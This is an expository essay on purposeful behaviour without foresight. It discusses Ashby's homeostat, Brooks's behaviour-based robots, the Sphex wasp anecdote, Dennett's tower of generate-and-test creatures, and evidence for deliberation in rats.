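An automatic pilot keeps an aeroplane level by moving the ailerons, the hinged surfaces on the wings that make it roll. When the aeroplane rolls to the right, the autopilot must move them to roll it back to the left. Ashby asks what would happen if someone connected the ailerons in reverse. After a small disturbance the autopilot would increase the roll, and it "would persist in its wrong action to the very end". A homeostat would also increase the roll at first. But when the roll passed the limit, its switches would start to move, and at the first suitable value it would bring the aeroplane back to level. From then on it would correct ordinary disturbances as a normal autopilot does.

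Ashby concedes that the homeostat is not well suited to flying and would need a gyroscope. A bigger problem is that testing a wrong setting for too long can do serious damage, a point he makes about ultrastable systems in general but does not apply to the aeroplane. The homeostat spends two or three seconds on each setting and changes nothing until the deviation is large, so an aeroplane near the ground might crash before the homeostat found a setting that worked.

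Ultrastability also lets the designer leave more unspecified, as the example shows. An engineer must connect an ordinary autopilot correctly, but could safely connect an ultrastable one at random. By Ashby's count, stabilizing an ordinary linear system of a thousand variables takes at least a thousand correct adjustments. An ultrastable system of the same size needs about six things specified, including its essential variables and where the switching limits lie relative to them. Ashby thought this might explain how an animal with a limited number of genes could have a well-adjusted brain.

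Di Paolo's slides distinguish ultrastability from ordinary regulation by two kinds of disturbance. The fast loop corrects frequent small pushes to the variables, while occasional lasting changes to the conditions may call for new rules. The homeostat is more persistent than any regulator with a fixed rule, since it returns to its goal after disturbances that would defeat such a regulator. It also has more means available than the thermostat, though fewer than its 390,625 combinations, because a combination counts as a different means only if it makes the magnets behave differently.

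Ashby did not think ultrastability put the homeostat in a category of its own. If an observer records the positions of its switches as well as its magnets, the homeostat follows one permanent rule, just as the autopilot does. It appears to change rules only to an observer who watches the magnets alone. Whether a system changes its rules therefore depends partly on which of its components an observer counts as part of the rules.

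### How long blind search takes

The homeostat has four magnets, and its trials often succeed quickly. Ashby saw that a larger machine of the same kind might never succeed, and he estimated how long three arrangements would take to become stable. Suppose a system has *N* parts, each with a chance *p* of becoming stable in any second. With *N* = 1,000 and *p* = 1/2, the average waits are as follows.

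| How the parts reach stability | Average wait | With *N* = 1,000 and *p* = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| All in the same second | 1/*p*^*N* | 2^1000 seconds, about 3 × 10^291 centuries |
| One after another, each keeping its success | *N*/*p* | 2,000 seconds, about 33 minutes |
| All searching at once, each keeping its success | About log₂ *N* + 1.3, when *p* = 1/2 | About 11 seconds |

The formulas in the first two rows are Ashby's. He mistakenly gives about eight minutes for the second arrangement, but his own formula gives 33. For the third, he says only that the wait is of the order of 1/*p*, or about half a second. That is too short, because the system isn't stable until its slowest part is. On average, 500 of the thousand parts are still unstable after one second and 250 after two, so getting down to one takes about ten seconds. These corrections don't change his conclusion, since minutes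 and seconds are both negligible beside 10^291 centuries.

Ashby's other illustration uses the last digits of car number plates. Someone who waits for ten cars in a row that end in 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9 needs about ten billion cars. Someone who waits for a 0, then for the next 1, and so on, needs about 100 (Ashby says about fifty). If the digits may come in any order, it takes about 29.

The first wait differs from the other two because partial success doesn't count. In the first arrangement, a system with 999 stable parts and one unstable part starts over. In the others, each part that becomes stable stays that way while the rest go on searching.

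Adapting one part at a time works only if the parts don't affect each other, and in animals they often do. Ashby's example is chewing, in which the right movement of the tongue depends on what the jaw is doing. He concluded that a system's complexity conflicts with its speed of adaptation. A fully connected system can represent a complex organism but takes impractically long to adapt, while a set of separate parts adapts quickly but can't represent such an organism. His solution was a system whose parts are connected at some times and independent at others. A learner driver may steer towards the pavement while changing gear, but a skilled driver can change gear without affecting the steering. Ashby thought adaptation requires people to separate unrelated activities as well as coordinate related ones.

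### What the homeostat lacks

The search is blind, because Ashby defines trial and error so that the next trial is not better than the last one, "but only different". The fast loop responds to the size and direction of a magnet's error, but the slow loop responds only to the fact that the magnet has passed its limit. A replanning pipeline has a broadly similar second loop, but it can use error messages when it writes a new plan.

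The homeostat makes no predictions, so it can respond to a danger only after a variable has started to move. Ashby imagines a homeostat connected to a powerful spring that would drag the magnets away if they passed through one particular state. The machine would take no step to avoid that state. He points out that animals have the same weakness, which is why a cat stalks its prey to keep the scene peaceful until the last moment. The homeostat also has no model of what it regulates. Ashby later co-wrote the "good regulator" theorem, which concerns whether a regulator needs one.

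The essential variables and their limits come from outside the system. Ashby chose the 45-degree limit himself, and he supposed that natural selection fixes the limits in animals. He also showed how a goal can vary. Suppose an ultrastable system keeps its input between 0 and 10, and a sensor converts a quantity *a* into the input 5*a* − 20. The system then holds *a* between 4 and 6. If someone changes the sensor so that it sends 5*a* + 5, the same system holds *a* between −1 and 1. Its goal has moved from 5 to 0 without any change inside it, but the person who changed the sensor chose the new goal.

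Di Paolo finds the notion of an essential variable unclear. He asks how such a variable can leave its limits without killing the animal and, if the animal survives, in what sense the variable was essential. Ashby answers the first question by placing the levels that trigger the slow loop inside the levels that kill. For example, pain usually comes before serious injury. But the warning levels must be in the right place, and in his theory only evolution puts them there. Ashby describes a seven-year-old girl who lacked this warning because she could not feel pain. When she was a baby, her mother several times smelled burning flesh and found her leaning against the hot stove.

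The homeostat also learns nothing that helps with the next disturbance. If it adapts to one set of conditions, then to another, and the first set returns, it searches again from scratch. As a partial remedy, Ashby switched a connection back and forth between two positions, and the machine eventually settled on a combination that was stable in both. This takes too long when one setting must suit many environments. If one setting in ten suits any given environment, and finding a setting for one environment takes a second, finding one that suits three takes about a minute and a half, and one that suits twenty takes 3.2 billion centuries.

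To accumulate skills, a system must therefore keep old settings apart from the ones it is still changing, but this can take a lot of space. Ashby noted in his journals (indexed at ashby.info) that giving each reaction its own room is wasteful, since *r* reactions would need about *r*² places. A hundred reactions would need about ten thousand.

### Simulations and robots

Di Paolo built on the idea in 2000 with a robot that moves towards light. The essential variables were the activity levels of the artificial neurons in its controller. When a neuron's activity was too high or too low, its connections could change. An evolutionary procedure, which repeatedly varies controllers and keeps the better ones, selected for robots that approached light with normal sensors and changed little internally. When Di Paolo swapped the left and right sensors, a robot became unstable, its connections began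 to change, and it eventually approached light again.

The robot had never encountered swapped sensors during its evolution, so its adaptation to them is a stronger result than a homeostat finding one of its built-in settings. It is also harder to interpret, because the limits apply only to the neurons' activity, and a robot could in principle become internally stable while ignoring the light. Selecting for both stability and approaching light presumably linked the two, but does not guarantee that every new stable state will include approaching light. In 2006 Di Paolo wrote that there were few ultrastable robots, although he considered Ashby's the only well-thought-out account of adaptation not based on a task.

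Williams (2006), in *Homeostatic adaptive networks*, simulated the homeostat and compared it with regulation in neural networks and ecosystems. The thesis concludes that a system's ability to adapt to a disturbance depends on the variety of responses it can produce. The homeostat is constrained in the same way, since searching cannot help if none of its settings is stable. Williams calls the change of settings "organisation death", because the system does not survive in its current form. Its goal can survive, though. The homeostat's limits stay the same when its switches move, which is a reason to identify its goal with those limits and not with any particular way of staying inside them.

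### Is it only luck?

When the homeostat was new, Ashby told journalists that it thought, in the sense that it acted on its own when its situation changed. Time's *The Thinking Machine*, which described the machine's 390,625 combinations as ways out of discomfort, replied that a seesaw, a compass needle and a sunflower do that too. Ashby answered that his machine adjusts to a greater variety of circumstances. The reversal experiments support him. If someone magnetises a compass needle the wrong way round, its marked end points south for good, whereas the homeostat recovers from a reversal of its own connections. This does not show that the machine thinks, and whether it counts as an agent is a separate question.

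A harder objection is that the homeostat merely waits until a good setting turns up. Ashby raised a version of this himself, writing that if people were like homeostats, waiting for one setting to give them all their adult abilities at a stroke, "we would wait for ever". He accepted that the trials are aimless, but in his view it is not luck that the machine rejects settings that fail and keeps the first that succeeds, just as natural selection keeps useful variations without producing them on purpose. He added that the wait becomes short when successes can accumulate. The billions of molecules in a visible crystal could never all fall into place at the same moment, but the crystal forms easily because they can join one at a time.

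This answers the objection for problems that can be split into separate parts. A kitten can learn to keep its distance from a fire without relearning how to walk. When every part of a problem depends on every other, Ashby's calculation is still an objection to his own machine, and a system needs either a better source of trials than a table of random numbers or some way to reject bad trials before acting on them.

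## Purposeful behaviour without an internal model: behaviour-based robots

A machine can avoid the homeostat's long search if its designer builds in responses that already suit its surroundings. In the 1980s Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argued that well-chosen responses can handle most of the tasks for which other researchers used maps and plans. On this view, a robot can cross a room, dodge the people in it and fetch an object without storing a description of the room or a list of steps. There were already hints of this in some much simpler machines.

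### Tortoises and vehicles

In the late 1940s the neurophysiologist Grey Walter built two small wheeled robots in Bristol and called them tortoises. Each had a light sensor, a touch switch under its shell, two motors and the electronic equivalent of two nerve cells. In the dark, the steering motor kept turning the front wheel and light sensor together, so the tortoise looped across the floor and scanned the room. A moderate light stopped the steering, and the tortoise drove towards it. A very bright light started the steering again, and the tortoise swerved away. As the battery ran down, the circuit became less sensitive, so the bright lamp in the hutch no longer repelled the tortoise, which drove in and recharged. No part of the circuit represented the hutch or the need for power.

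Each tortoise also carried a small lamp that went out whenever the steering stopped. When a tortoise turned towards its lamp's reflection in a mirror, the light stopped the steering and so put the lamp out. With the light gone, the steering restarted and the lamp came on again. The tortoise flickered and jigged as this cycle repeated, and Walter remarked that a biologist who saw an animal do this might credit it with recognising itself.

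In his book *Vehicles* (1984), the neuroanatomist Valentino Braitenberg described such machines as a thought experiment. One vehicle has two light sensors at the front and two driven wheels at the back, and each sensor turns the wheel it is wired to faster as it receives more light. Suppose the wheels are 10 centimetres apart and a lamp stands ahead and to the left, so that the left sensor drives its wheel at 12 centimetres per second and the right sensor drives its wheel at 8. If each sensor is wired to the wheel on its own side, the left wheel runs faster and the vehicle turns right, away from the lamp, at (12 − 8)/10 = 0.4 radians, or about 23 degrees, per second. It slows down as it gets further away, so it seems to fear the light. If the wires cross, the vehicle turns left at the same rate until it faces the lamp. It then accelerates as both sensors receive more light, until it hits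 the lamp, so it seems to attack the light.

The whole difference comes from crossing two wires. Braitenberg concluded that people who see only the behaviour tend to imagine a more complicated mechanism than the vehicle has.

### Control in layers

Robot builders had usually divided control into a sequence of steps in which the robot sensed the world, built a representation of it, made a plan, carried out the plan and drove the motors. A robot could not run until every step was built. Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, divided control by behaviour instead. He built and debugged a complete controller that only kept the robot from touching things, then added layers on top without altering it. He called this a subsumption architecture, because each new layer can take over the role of those below. The robot was about 17 inches (43 centimetres) across and carried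 a ring of twelve sonars.

| Layer | What it takes in | What it does | How it overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: avoid contact | Sonar echoes | Moves away from nearby objects and halts if one is dead ahead | |
| 1: wander | The "force" that layer 0 computes from the echoes | Picks a new heading about every ten seconds and bends it around obstacles | Its commands replace layer 0's commands to run away |
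| 2: explore | The position of a distant open space, and the distance the wheels have rolled | Heads for that space | It blocks wandering while it looks, then substitutes its own headings |

Layer 0 computes a repulsive force from each detected object, inversely proportional to the square of its distance. A wall one metre to the left therefore pushes four times as hard as a wall two metres to the right, and the robot moves right.

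Each layer consists of small modules that send messages along wires. A module in a higher layer can suppress an input to a lower layer, replacing the usual message with its own for a set time. It can also inhibit an output, blocking the message without replacing it. The lower layer keeps running throughout, so when the higher layer has nothing to send, the lower layer's messages get through again and the robot falls back on simpler behaviour.

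With layer 0 alone, the robot found an open space and stayed there until something came near, and two people could herd it through doors. With layer 2, a faulty sonar reading occasionally placed its target behind a wall. The robot drove up to the wall until the pull of the target and the push of the wall roughly cancelled out, and stopped. After a few seconds it turned to a different part of the room and set off again. One module had detected that the robot was idle, and its fixed response to idleness was to look for open space. A spectator would say that the robot had given up and chosen a new goal, but nothing in it registered a failure.

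Brooks ran the robot for only a few hours, and he noted that the people who got in its way moved slowly. But the trials support a principle he took from the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon. Complex behaviour may reflect a complex environment, and the complexity may be something an observer ascribes. Simon's example was an ant whose path is complicated because the beach it walks across is complicated.

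### "The world is its own best model"

This slogan comes from Brooks's later papers. He meant that the world is always up to date and leaves out no detail, so a robot that senses the right things often enough doesn't need to store a copy. In 1986 he had not gone that far. Layer 2 stored its target as an angle and a distance, and tracked its progress by adding up the robot's own movements. The next layer on his list was to build a map and plan routes, and he called map making crucially important. In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks (1991) argued that the design of ordinary computers had strongly influenced models of thought, and that intelligence in living things is completely different.

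Herbert, a robot that his student Jonathan Connell programmed in the late 1980s, comes closer to the slogan. It wandered around the MIT offices and took empty drink cans from people's desks. According to Brooks, its behaviour modules sent each other no messages at all. Each connected some sensors to a network that settled which module's commands reached the motors. Picking up a can went like this:

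1. Herbert wanders and follows walls, and infrared sensors keep it from bumping into things.
2. A laser scanner detects a shape like a can. One module responds by driving the wheels until the arm faces that shape, and then the wheels stop.
3. The arm modules receive no signal that there is a can. They monitor the wheels, and when the wheels are still, the arm starts to move.
4. The arm searches the desk until its sensors find the can, and it brings one finger to either side.
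5. The can interrupts an infrared beam between the fingers, and the hand closes.
6. The closed grip triggers the arm to pull back.

The sequence resembles a plan to find, approach, reach and grasp, but Herbert does not store this order anywhere. Each action changes the world in a way that triggers the next. When someone put a can straight into Herbert's open hand, the hand closed and the arm drew back, although Herbert had done no searching. A robot following a stored list of steps might have dropped the can and gone to look for one. A drawback of Herbert's design is that the arm should start reaching whenever the wheels stop, even if there is no can.

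Pengi, a program that Philip Agre and David Chapman wrote at MIT in 1987, did something similar in a video game. The player moves a penguin through a maze of ice blocks, runs from bees and kills them by kicking blocks at them. A conventional planner would give each block and bee a name and a position, then reason about them all. Pengi tracked only what mattered at the moment, using descriptions such as "the bee that is chasing me", which applied to whichever bee was doing so. It could get behind a block and kick it at a bee without a plan. Agre and Chapman wrote that it played badly. Its vision was simulated, so it is weak evidence about seeing. They hoped the approach would extend to abstract reasoning, as the title of their 1986 paper, "Abstract Reasoning as Emergent from Concrete Activity", indicates.

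### Kirsh's objection: things out of sight

The cognitive scientist David Kirsh accepted much of this. In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, Kirsh (1991) wrote that representation can be exchanged for control when the situation in front of a creature contains enough information to settle what it should do next. His example is a jigsaw puzzle. The player doesn't need to look ahead, because a piece either fits a gap or does not, a correct placement never spoils a later one, and a player who is unsure can try a piece and see.

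He then listed tasks that lack these features. Some depend on what other agents will do, or on events the creature can't yet sense. Some require it to use advice from someone with a different point of view, or to solve a problem such as how much paper will wrap a parcel. Others, such as conversation and music, are creative and have no stimulus to respond to. Making tea for guests can mix the two kinds. Pouring and stirring may need only perception, but the number of cups depends on people in another room, and loading the tray depends on the items still to come and on the route to the parlour.

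Simple memory does not remove the difficulty. A device with a few internal states can be set up to expect *Y* whenever it has met *X*. But if a situation could develop in several ways that call for different actions, a creature has to weigh the possibilities against each other, and Kirsh found it hard to see how it could do that without concepts. As Kirsh read him, Brooks would reply that consulting an organised memory takes too long for most actions. Kirsh answered that speakers choose among dozens of words in a few hundred milliseconds, and certainly use concepts to do so.

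The argument is strong for absent things. Herbert could not go first to the office where it had found most cans the day before, because nothing visible from the corridor marked that office. But dealing with other agents may not always require prediction, since Brooks's first layer got out of people's way by responding to where they were.

### The difficulty of adding layers

Engineers who tried Brooks's method on their own vehicle around 1990 found that the lower layers did need to change, although he had promised they never would. The upper layers interfered with the inner workings of the lower ones, so nobody could design them separately, and a small change to the vehicle could mean redesigning the whole controller.

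The solution in Herbert was to remove the wires between modules, so that they affected each other only through the world. The engineers found this useful in only a few cases, because very similar states of the world could call for different actions. For example, a can someone left on a desk looks the same as a can a robot has just delivered there. Kirsh's objection applies here too, because the two cans differ in their history, which is not visible in the scene.

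### Brooks's answers

Brooks denied ever proposing robots with no representation at all. *Intelligence without Representation*, a history named after his best-known paper, quotes him calling this criticism "invalid". He had rejected traditional representation schemes, in which a robot keeps an objective list of individual things and tracks each over time. He also rejected explicit representations of goals, but he allowed partial models of the world.

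This narrows the dispute to whether a robot needs symbols that it can combine and manipulate. Kirsh had pointed out that the wires in Brooks's robots carry signals that vary with features of the surroundings, and that if this is enough for representation, the robots contain many representations. However, the rejection of explicit goals does not fit the 1986 robot, which had a module that took a goal as input, given as an angle to turn and a distance to travel.

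Brooks could also point to Toto, a robot that another of his students, Maja Matarić, built around 1990. Toto followed walls and assigned a separate module to each landmark it met. When someone chose a destination, that landmark's module sent out a signal that spread through neighbouring modules, and the robot followed the signal back to its source. Toto could therefore head for a place it could not see. This answers Kirsh's objection in the case of places, but it largely concedes his point, because the linked modules amount to a map.

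His broadest answer was an argument from evolution. Evolution took far longer to produce animals that perceive and move well than to get from those animals to ones that reason, so he inferred that reasoning must be fairly simple once perception and movement are in place. The inference is shaky, because a step that evolution took quickly may still be hard for an engineer to copy.

### The wasp that was supposed to repeat itself forever

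The digger wasp *Sphex* is the standard example of an animal whose behaviour is controlled by triggers. The wasp brings a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it on the threshold, goes in as if to inspect, then comes out and drags the cricket in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she puts it back on the threshold and inspects again, supposedly as often as the experimenter repeats the move. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for such mindless routine. Dennett retold the story over about thirty years, and Brooks repeated it in a 2002 book.

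Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the anecdote to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who in 1879 reported moving one wasp's cricket forty times. Fabre described another colony of the same species in the same chapter, whose wasps dragged the cricket straight in after two or three trials. The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham tested a related wasp on three days, and she broke the routine after four to seven trials. The engineer Dean Wooldridge probably got the story from a popular book that reported the Peckhams' result directly after Fabre's. He left out the Peckhams' result and Fabre's name in his own 1963 book, and cognitive scientists copied his version.

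The largest test that Keijzer describes is Jane Brockmann's, published in 1985. She moved the prey of 31 wasps to as many as fifteen different positions each. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all fifteen times, ten dragged the prey in sooner, five gave up looking for it, and four did not finish for other reasons. Repetition was therefore common but not universal, and because the trials stopped at fifteen, they can't show whether any wasp would repeat the visit endlessly. The visit may also have a use. Some digger wasps have to enter the burrow to turn round before they can pull the prey in, and Brockmann thought the repetition kept prey from getting stuck in the entrance.

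Keijzer suggests that the story appeals to people because they sort things into agents and non-agents almost automatically, and seeing an experimenter completely control the wasp moves her from agent to non-agent. Yet the wasp also shows persistence by repeatedly bringing the cricket back to the threshold, and Fabre himself wrote that her persistence outlasted his.

### What the surroundings contribute

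In a tidy office, Herbert might collect as many cans as a robot that plans. That wouldn't show that Herbert looks ahead, because its surroundings determine the order of its steps. If the cans were in a closed drawer, a planner could open it to reach cans it can't see, but Herbert would have nothing to respond to. Walter's tortoise depended on its surroundings in the same way. It reached its charger only because a bright lamp stood there, and if the lamp were moved, a tortoise with a low battery would drive to the lamp instead.

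Herbert did succeed in the office, but a score for persistence or plasticity applies to a machine in a particular range of surroundings and is a poor guide to its behaviour outside that range. Whether a machine that reaches enough different goals must contain a world model is a question for theorems. An observer can also underrate an animal by judging it from one contrived disturbance, as Wooldridge did. In Brockmann's test, 22 wasps either completed all the trials or broke the routine. Ten broke it, and a fixed chain of triggers like Herbert's does not explain why they did so after several repeats rather than at the first.

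## Trials run in the head: Dennett's tower of generate-and-test

Ashby's homeostat finds a good setting only by trying bad ones on itself, and Herbert, the can-collecting robot, never weighs an action before taking it. Dennett ranked minds by where their options come from and what tests them. The idea goes back to *Why the Law of Effect Will Not Go Away* (Dennett, 1975), named after the principle that animals repeat successful actions and abandon unsuccessful ones. Dennett argued there that psychology must not explain intelligence by placing something intelligent inside the head. Explanations by natural selection avoid this, because they show how blind variation and survival produce good designs. He therefore looked for the same pattern of generating and testing options in learning and thought.

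In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) and *Kinds of Minds* (1996), Dennett arranged creatures in a tower with four floors. He named them after Charles Darwin, the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, the philosopher Karl Popper and the psychologist Richard Gregory.

| Creature | Where options come from | What tests them | What an error costs | What lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | Mutation and recombination of genes | Survival and reproduction | The animal's life, or its offspring | The survivors' genes |
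| Skinnerian | Actions the animal tries out | Reward and punishment | Pain, sickness or wasted effort, and sometimes death | Actions that paid off |
| Popperian | Actions the animal considers | Information inside the animal, then the world | Very little, if the bad option fails inside | Actions that paid off, and the information |
| Gregorian | The animal's own ideas and other people's | Inner tests improved by words and other tools, then the world | Very little, unless the borrowed idea is wrong | Tools and sayings that outlive their inventors |

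The groups nest. People are Gregorian, but they also learn by reward and inherit much of their wiring.

A Skinnerian creature needs built-in reinforcers, which make some results feel good and others bad. An animal born with them reversed would learn just as efficiently to do what harms it, and Dennett notes that it would be doomed. A Popperian creature also needs a filter that rejects bad actions before the creature performs them. In Popper's phrase, this "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead". A Gregorian creature improves its options and its filter with things other people have designed. Gregory's example was scissors, which are a product of intelligence and also make their user more intelligent. Dennett considered words the most important of these tools.

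### One food problem on four floors

Suppose ten kinds of berry grow on an island and only one is safe. Each meal of any other kind makes an animal sick and has a one-in-five chance of killing it. A hundred animals of one type arrive, and each needs to find the safe berry.

- The Darwinian animals are born with a fixed taste for one kind, and ten of them happen to like the safe one. The others eat the same bad berry until it kills them, which takes five meals on average.
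- The Skinnerian animals try the kinds in random order and drop each one that makes them sick. Learning from a single bad meal is generous to them, since conditioning often takes many trials.
- The Popperian animals do the same, but first reject seven of the bad kinds because they smell like something that once made them ill.
- The Gregorian animals have heard from someone which berry is safe.

| Creature | Bad meals among the 100 | Deaths |
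|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | 450 | 90 |
| Skinnerian | about 277 | about 55 |
| Popperian | about 93 | about 19 |
| Gregorian | 0 | 0 |

The lower numbers leave out some harms and risks. The Popperian animals' rule about smells came from earlier sickness, either their own or their ancestors', and if the safe berry also smelled bad, the rule would keep them from the only good food. Somebody also had to discover the safe berry for the Gregorian animals. If Skinnerian explorers had gone one at a time until one survived, the discovery would have taken about six bad meals and one death on average. However, that harm happens only once, no matter how many animals are then told which berry is safe.

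Knowledge copied from others can also go out of date. Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, describes a model by Alan Rogers in which some animals learn by trial and error and others copy those around them. Copiers avoid the effort of learning, so they spread. But the right behaviour changes from time to time, and when most animals are copiers, they mostly copy each other's outdated habits. The population settles at a mixture in which copiers and learners do equally well. Since the learners do no better than they would without copiers, the average animal gains nothing from copying.

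### What counts as an inner trial

A Popperian creature's filter must contain information about the world, but it doesn't have to replicate the world. Dennett jokes that an exact replica would include a little hot stove that could burn the little finger in your head. Pilots can avoid fatal errors by practising in a flight simulator or, less effectively, by reading a book about what might go wrong.

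Dennett even counted bodily reactions as filters on possible actions. An infant who has never fallen won't crawl onto a sheet of glass above an apparent drop. A rat that eats a new food and is then given a drug that makes it sick will avoid that food. By this standard, Popperian creatures include mammals, birds, reptiles, amphibians, fish and many invertebrates.

Godfrey-Smith thinks this standard is far too low. If an animal only has to use experience to filter its actions, then classical conditioning, which taught Pavlov's dogs to expect food when a bell rang, is enough. A nematode worm with 302 neurons can learn this way. He argues that the inner process keeps the pattern of variation and selection only if the animal assesses what would happen if it acted. People can do this, but he thinks it is unclear whether any other animal can. The island animals that reject berries by smell would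 pass Dennett's test but fail Godfrey-Smith's, because they never consider what eating the berry would do.

Dennett later moved partway towards this view. In *Comment to Clatterbuck* (2018), he placed the rat that avoids the food somewhere between Skinnerian and Popperian creatures. Its aversion is useful for the same reason as foresight, but the rat relies on a smell and is easy to trick.

Rats store information they have no immediate use for. In the 1930s and 1940s, behaviourists let rats explore a maze with no food in it. When they later put something the rats valued in the maze, these rats found it much faster than rats new to the maze. This shows that rats can learn a layout without a detectable reward, but they could do so without ever trying out a route in their heads.

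### Rats at a fork

Rats that hesitate provide more direct evidence. At a fork in a maze, a rat sometimes pauses and looks back and forth between the paths, which psychologists in the 1930s named vicarious trial and error. *A Robotic Approach to Understanding the Role and the Mechanism* recounts an experiment by Edward Tolman in which rats had to learn that a black door led to food and a white door to an empty room. According to *The hippocampus and exploration*, Tolman described three phases in such learning. Rats first choose at random without turning their heads, then turn them often while their choices improve, and stop turning them once they have mastered the task.

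In *Neural Ensembles in CA3 Transiently Encode Paths Forward of the Animal*, Johnson and Redish (2007) recorded from place cells in the hippocampus of rats. Each place cell fires mainly when the rat is in a particular spot, so researchers can estimate a rat's location from the activity of many cells. As rats chose between paths, the estimated location moved ahead of the animal, first down one path and then down the other. It went ahead more often than behind, which counts against the idea that the cells were only replaying the path the rat had just taken.

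Redish came to treat this as evidence of deliberation, and his review *Vicarious trial and error* (2016) links the sweeps to the old idea that a pausing rat is thinking about the future. *Interactions between deliberation and delay-discounting in rats*, by Papale, Stott and colleagues, lists two older alternatives, that the rat is exploring or that it is resolving a conflict between signals.

The sweeps look like a way of generating options, but a Popperian creature must also test them, and a sequence of places doesn't show that the rat compares what it would gain at each. *Place cells on a maze encode routes rather than destinations* found that the cells' activity revealed which route a rat was about to take, and that the activity differed between two routes to the same goal. Gobbo, Mitchell-Heggs and colleagues (2022), in *Neuronal signature of spatial decision-making during navigation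 by freely moving rats*, could predict a rat's destination and path from activity in the five seconds before it entered an arena. That is good evidence of preparation, but a rat could prepare one route without considering any others.

Bett, Allison and colleagues (2012), in *The neural substrates of deliberative decision making*, tested whether the behaviour depends on the hippocampus. They damaged it in six rats, destroying about 60% of its cell layers on average, and gave five others a sham operation. The rats searched a maze for food in one of four boxes. The food stayed in the same place for nine more trials after a rat found it, and then the experimenters moved it. They made the rats jump a 14-centimetre gap to reach a box so that mistakes would take more effort.

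The damaged rats chose the wrong box more often than the sham-operated rats, both before and after they had found the food, but over all the trials they turned their heads about as often. The sham-operated rats turned their heads more before they had found the food than afterwards, while the damaged rats showed no significant change. This is weak evidence that the groups differed, because they were very small and the change was tested in each one separately. In another task, where the rats chose between a black curtain and a white one, the damage affected neither their learning nor their head-turning. A rat can evidently look back and forth without an intact hippocampus, so the movement alone doesn't prove that a sweep is taking place.

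It is also unclear whether the pause helps. Bett and colleagues counted more head turns on trials that ended in an error than on the trials just before and after. But in a task where the rule changed, *Flexible decision-making is related to strategy learning, vicarious trial and error* found that trials with head-turning were far more likely to end in a correct choice. Difficulty may explain the conflict. *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?* reports that animals turn their heads when decisions are hard and stop when they are easy, and hard decisions also produce more errors. In *Vicarious Trial-and-Error Is Enhanced During Deliberation in Human Virtual Navigation*, people also paused longer and turned farther when an offer was hard to judge.

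On balance, the sweeps make it plausible that rats run something like inner trials of routes. A stronger test would be to interrupt the sweeps at the moment of choice and see whether the choices get worse. The evidence does not support Dennett's broad class of Popperian creatures, because *Five Breakthroughs* reports no known study that shows this pausing outside mammals. Other animals might still run inner trials without turning their heads.

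### A higher floor is not a stronger goal

Dennett's tower ranks creatures by how they test their options, not by how goal-directed they are. *Active Inference, epistemic value, and vicarious trial and error* (Pezzulo, Cartoni and colleagues, 2016) simulates rats in a T-shaped maze and describes a shift from slow, versatile deliberation to fast, inflexible habit. The forward sweeps appear early in learning and soon disappear. A practised rat that runs straight to the food therefore behaves more like a Skinnerian creature than it did as a beginner, yet it reaches the food more reliably. If higher floors meant more goal-directedness, the rat would become less goal-directed as it got better at reaching its goal.

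The shift can reverse when something unexpected happens. Hasz and Redish (2018), in a corrigendum to their study of rats making two choices in a row, report that head-turning at the first choice point fell as the rats repeated a choice. Head-turning at the second choice point rose only after an unexpected transition.

A Skinnerian creature can also be more stubborn than a Popperian one. If goats strip the safe bush on the island, a Skinnerian animal with a strong habit may go back for days, until enough wasted trips weaken the habit. A Popperian animal that saw the goats could look elsewhere right away. The Skinnerian animal is more persistent if the goal is the bush, but the Popperian animal is more successful if the goal is food, so their ranking depends on which goal an observer assigns.

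Animals on the ground floor of the tower can be stubborn too. In *The Role of Language in Intelligence*, Dennett (1994) describes an experiment by Wilsson in which beavers plastered mud on loudspeakers playing recordings of running water. Dennett attributes this to a "need to know" design, in which evolution gives each part of the control system only as much information as its job requires. This works well in predictable surroundings. In unpredictable ones, he thinks a "commando team" design does better, because each part has enough information about the whole project to improvise.

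Inner trials probably increase plasticity, since they let an animal find a new means without first coming across it by accident. But the tower doesn't measure how far ahead an animal looks. Dennett's loose standard puts a rat deterred by a smell on the same floor as an animal that works out several steps in advance. It would likewise group AI agents that check one action with those that search through long plans.

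### Are there really separate floors?

Godfrey-Smith keeps the lower part of the tower but adds a floor for "Humean" creatures, named after David Hume, which learn that one event predicts another, as Pavlov's dogs did. They don't need to register whether their own actions turn out well. Surveys of animals suggest that every species that learns from rewards can also learn such associations, but many species that learn associations have not shown learning from rewards. Associative learning therefore probably evolved first.

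Above the Skinnerian floor, Godfrey-Smith finds a network of abilities that animals can combine in different ways. Bees that have learned to choose the larger of two objects can apply the rule to objects of new sizes. Red-footed tortoises and stingrays can imitate, although neither is notably social, so an animal can learn from others without first being able to run trials in its head. Causal reasoning is another separate ability. An animal that sees wind shake fruit from a branch might learn to look for fruit on windy days, but realising that it could shake the branch itself takes something more. When Alex Taylor and colleagues gave New Caledonian crows a puzzle of this kind, the crows failed and two-year-old children passed. Godfrey-Smith treats this picture as provisional, because it is hard to show that an animal lacks an ability.

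Dennett could accept much of this. He called the tower "outrageously oversimplified" from the start and expected different lineages to have climbed it in overlapping and uneven ways. In 2018 he called the four creatures cartoons that mark important innovations, and said real animals fall between them.

Dennett also thought comprehension comes in degrees. His book *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017) describes many cases of "competence without comprehension", where a creature does something well without understanding it. In a reply to the philosopher Hayley Clatterbuck's discussion of the book, he wrote that comprehension is almost always optional and, where it exists, is "both partial and variable, even in our own species". Children use words before they understand what words are, and adults adjust their meanings to other people's, mostly without noticing. On this view, a creature can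 run useful inner trials while understanding very little of why they work.

For the same reason, Dennett warned against taking his own descriptions from the intentional stance too literally. He wrote that Skinnerian creatures ask themselves what to do next, while Popperian creatures first ask themselves what to think about next. He added that both only have to behave as if they had asked these questions.

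## The intentional stance: a system has the goals that best predict it

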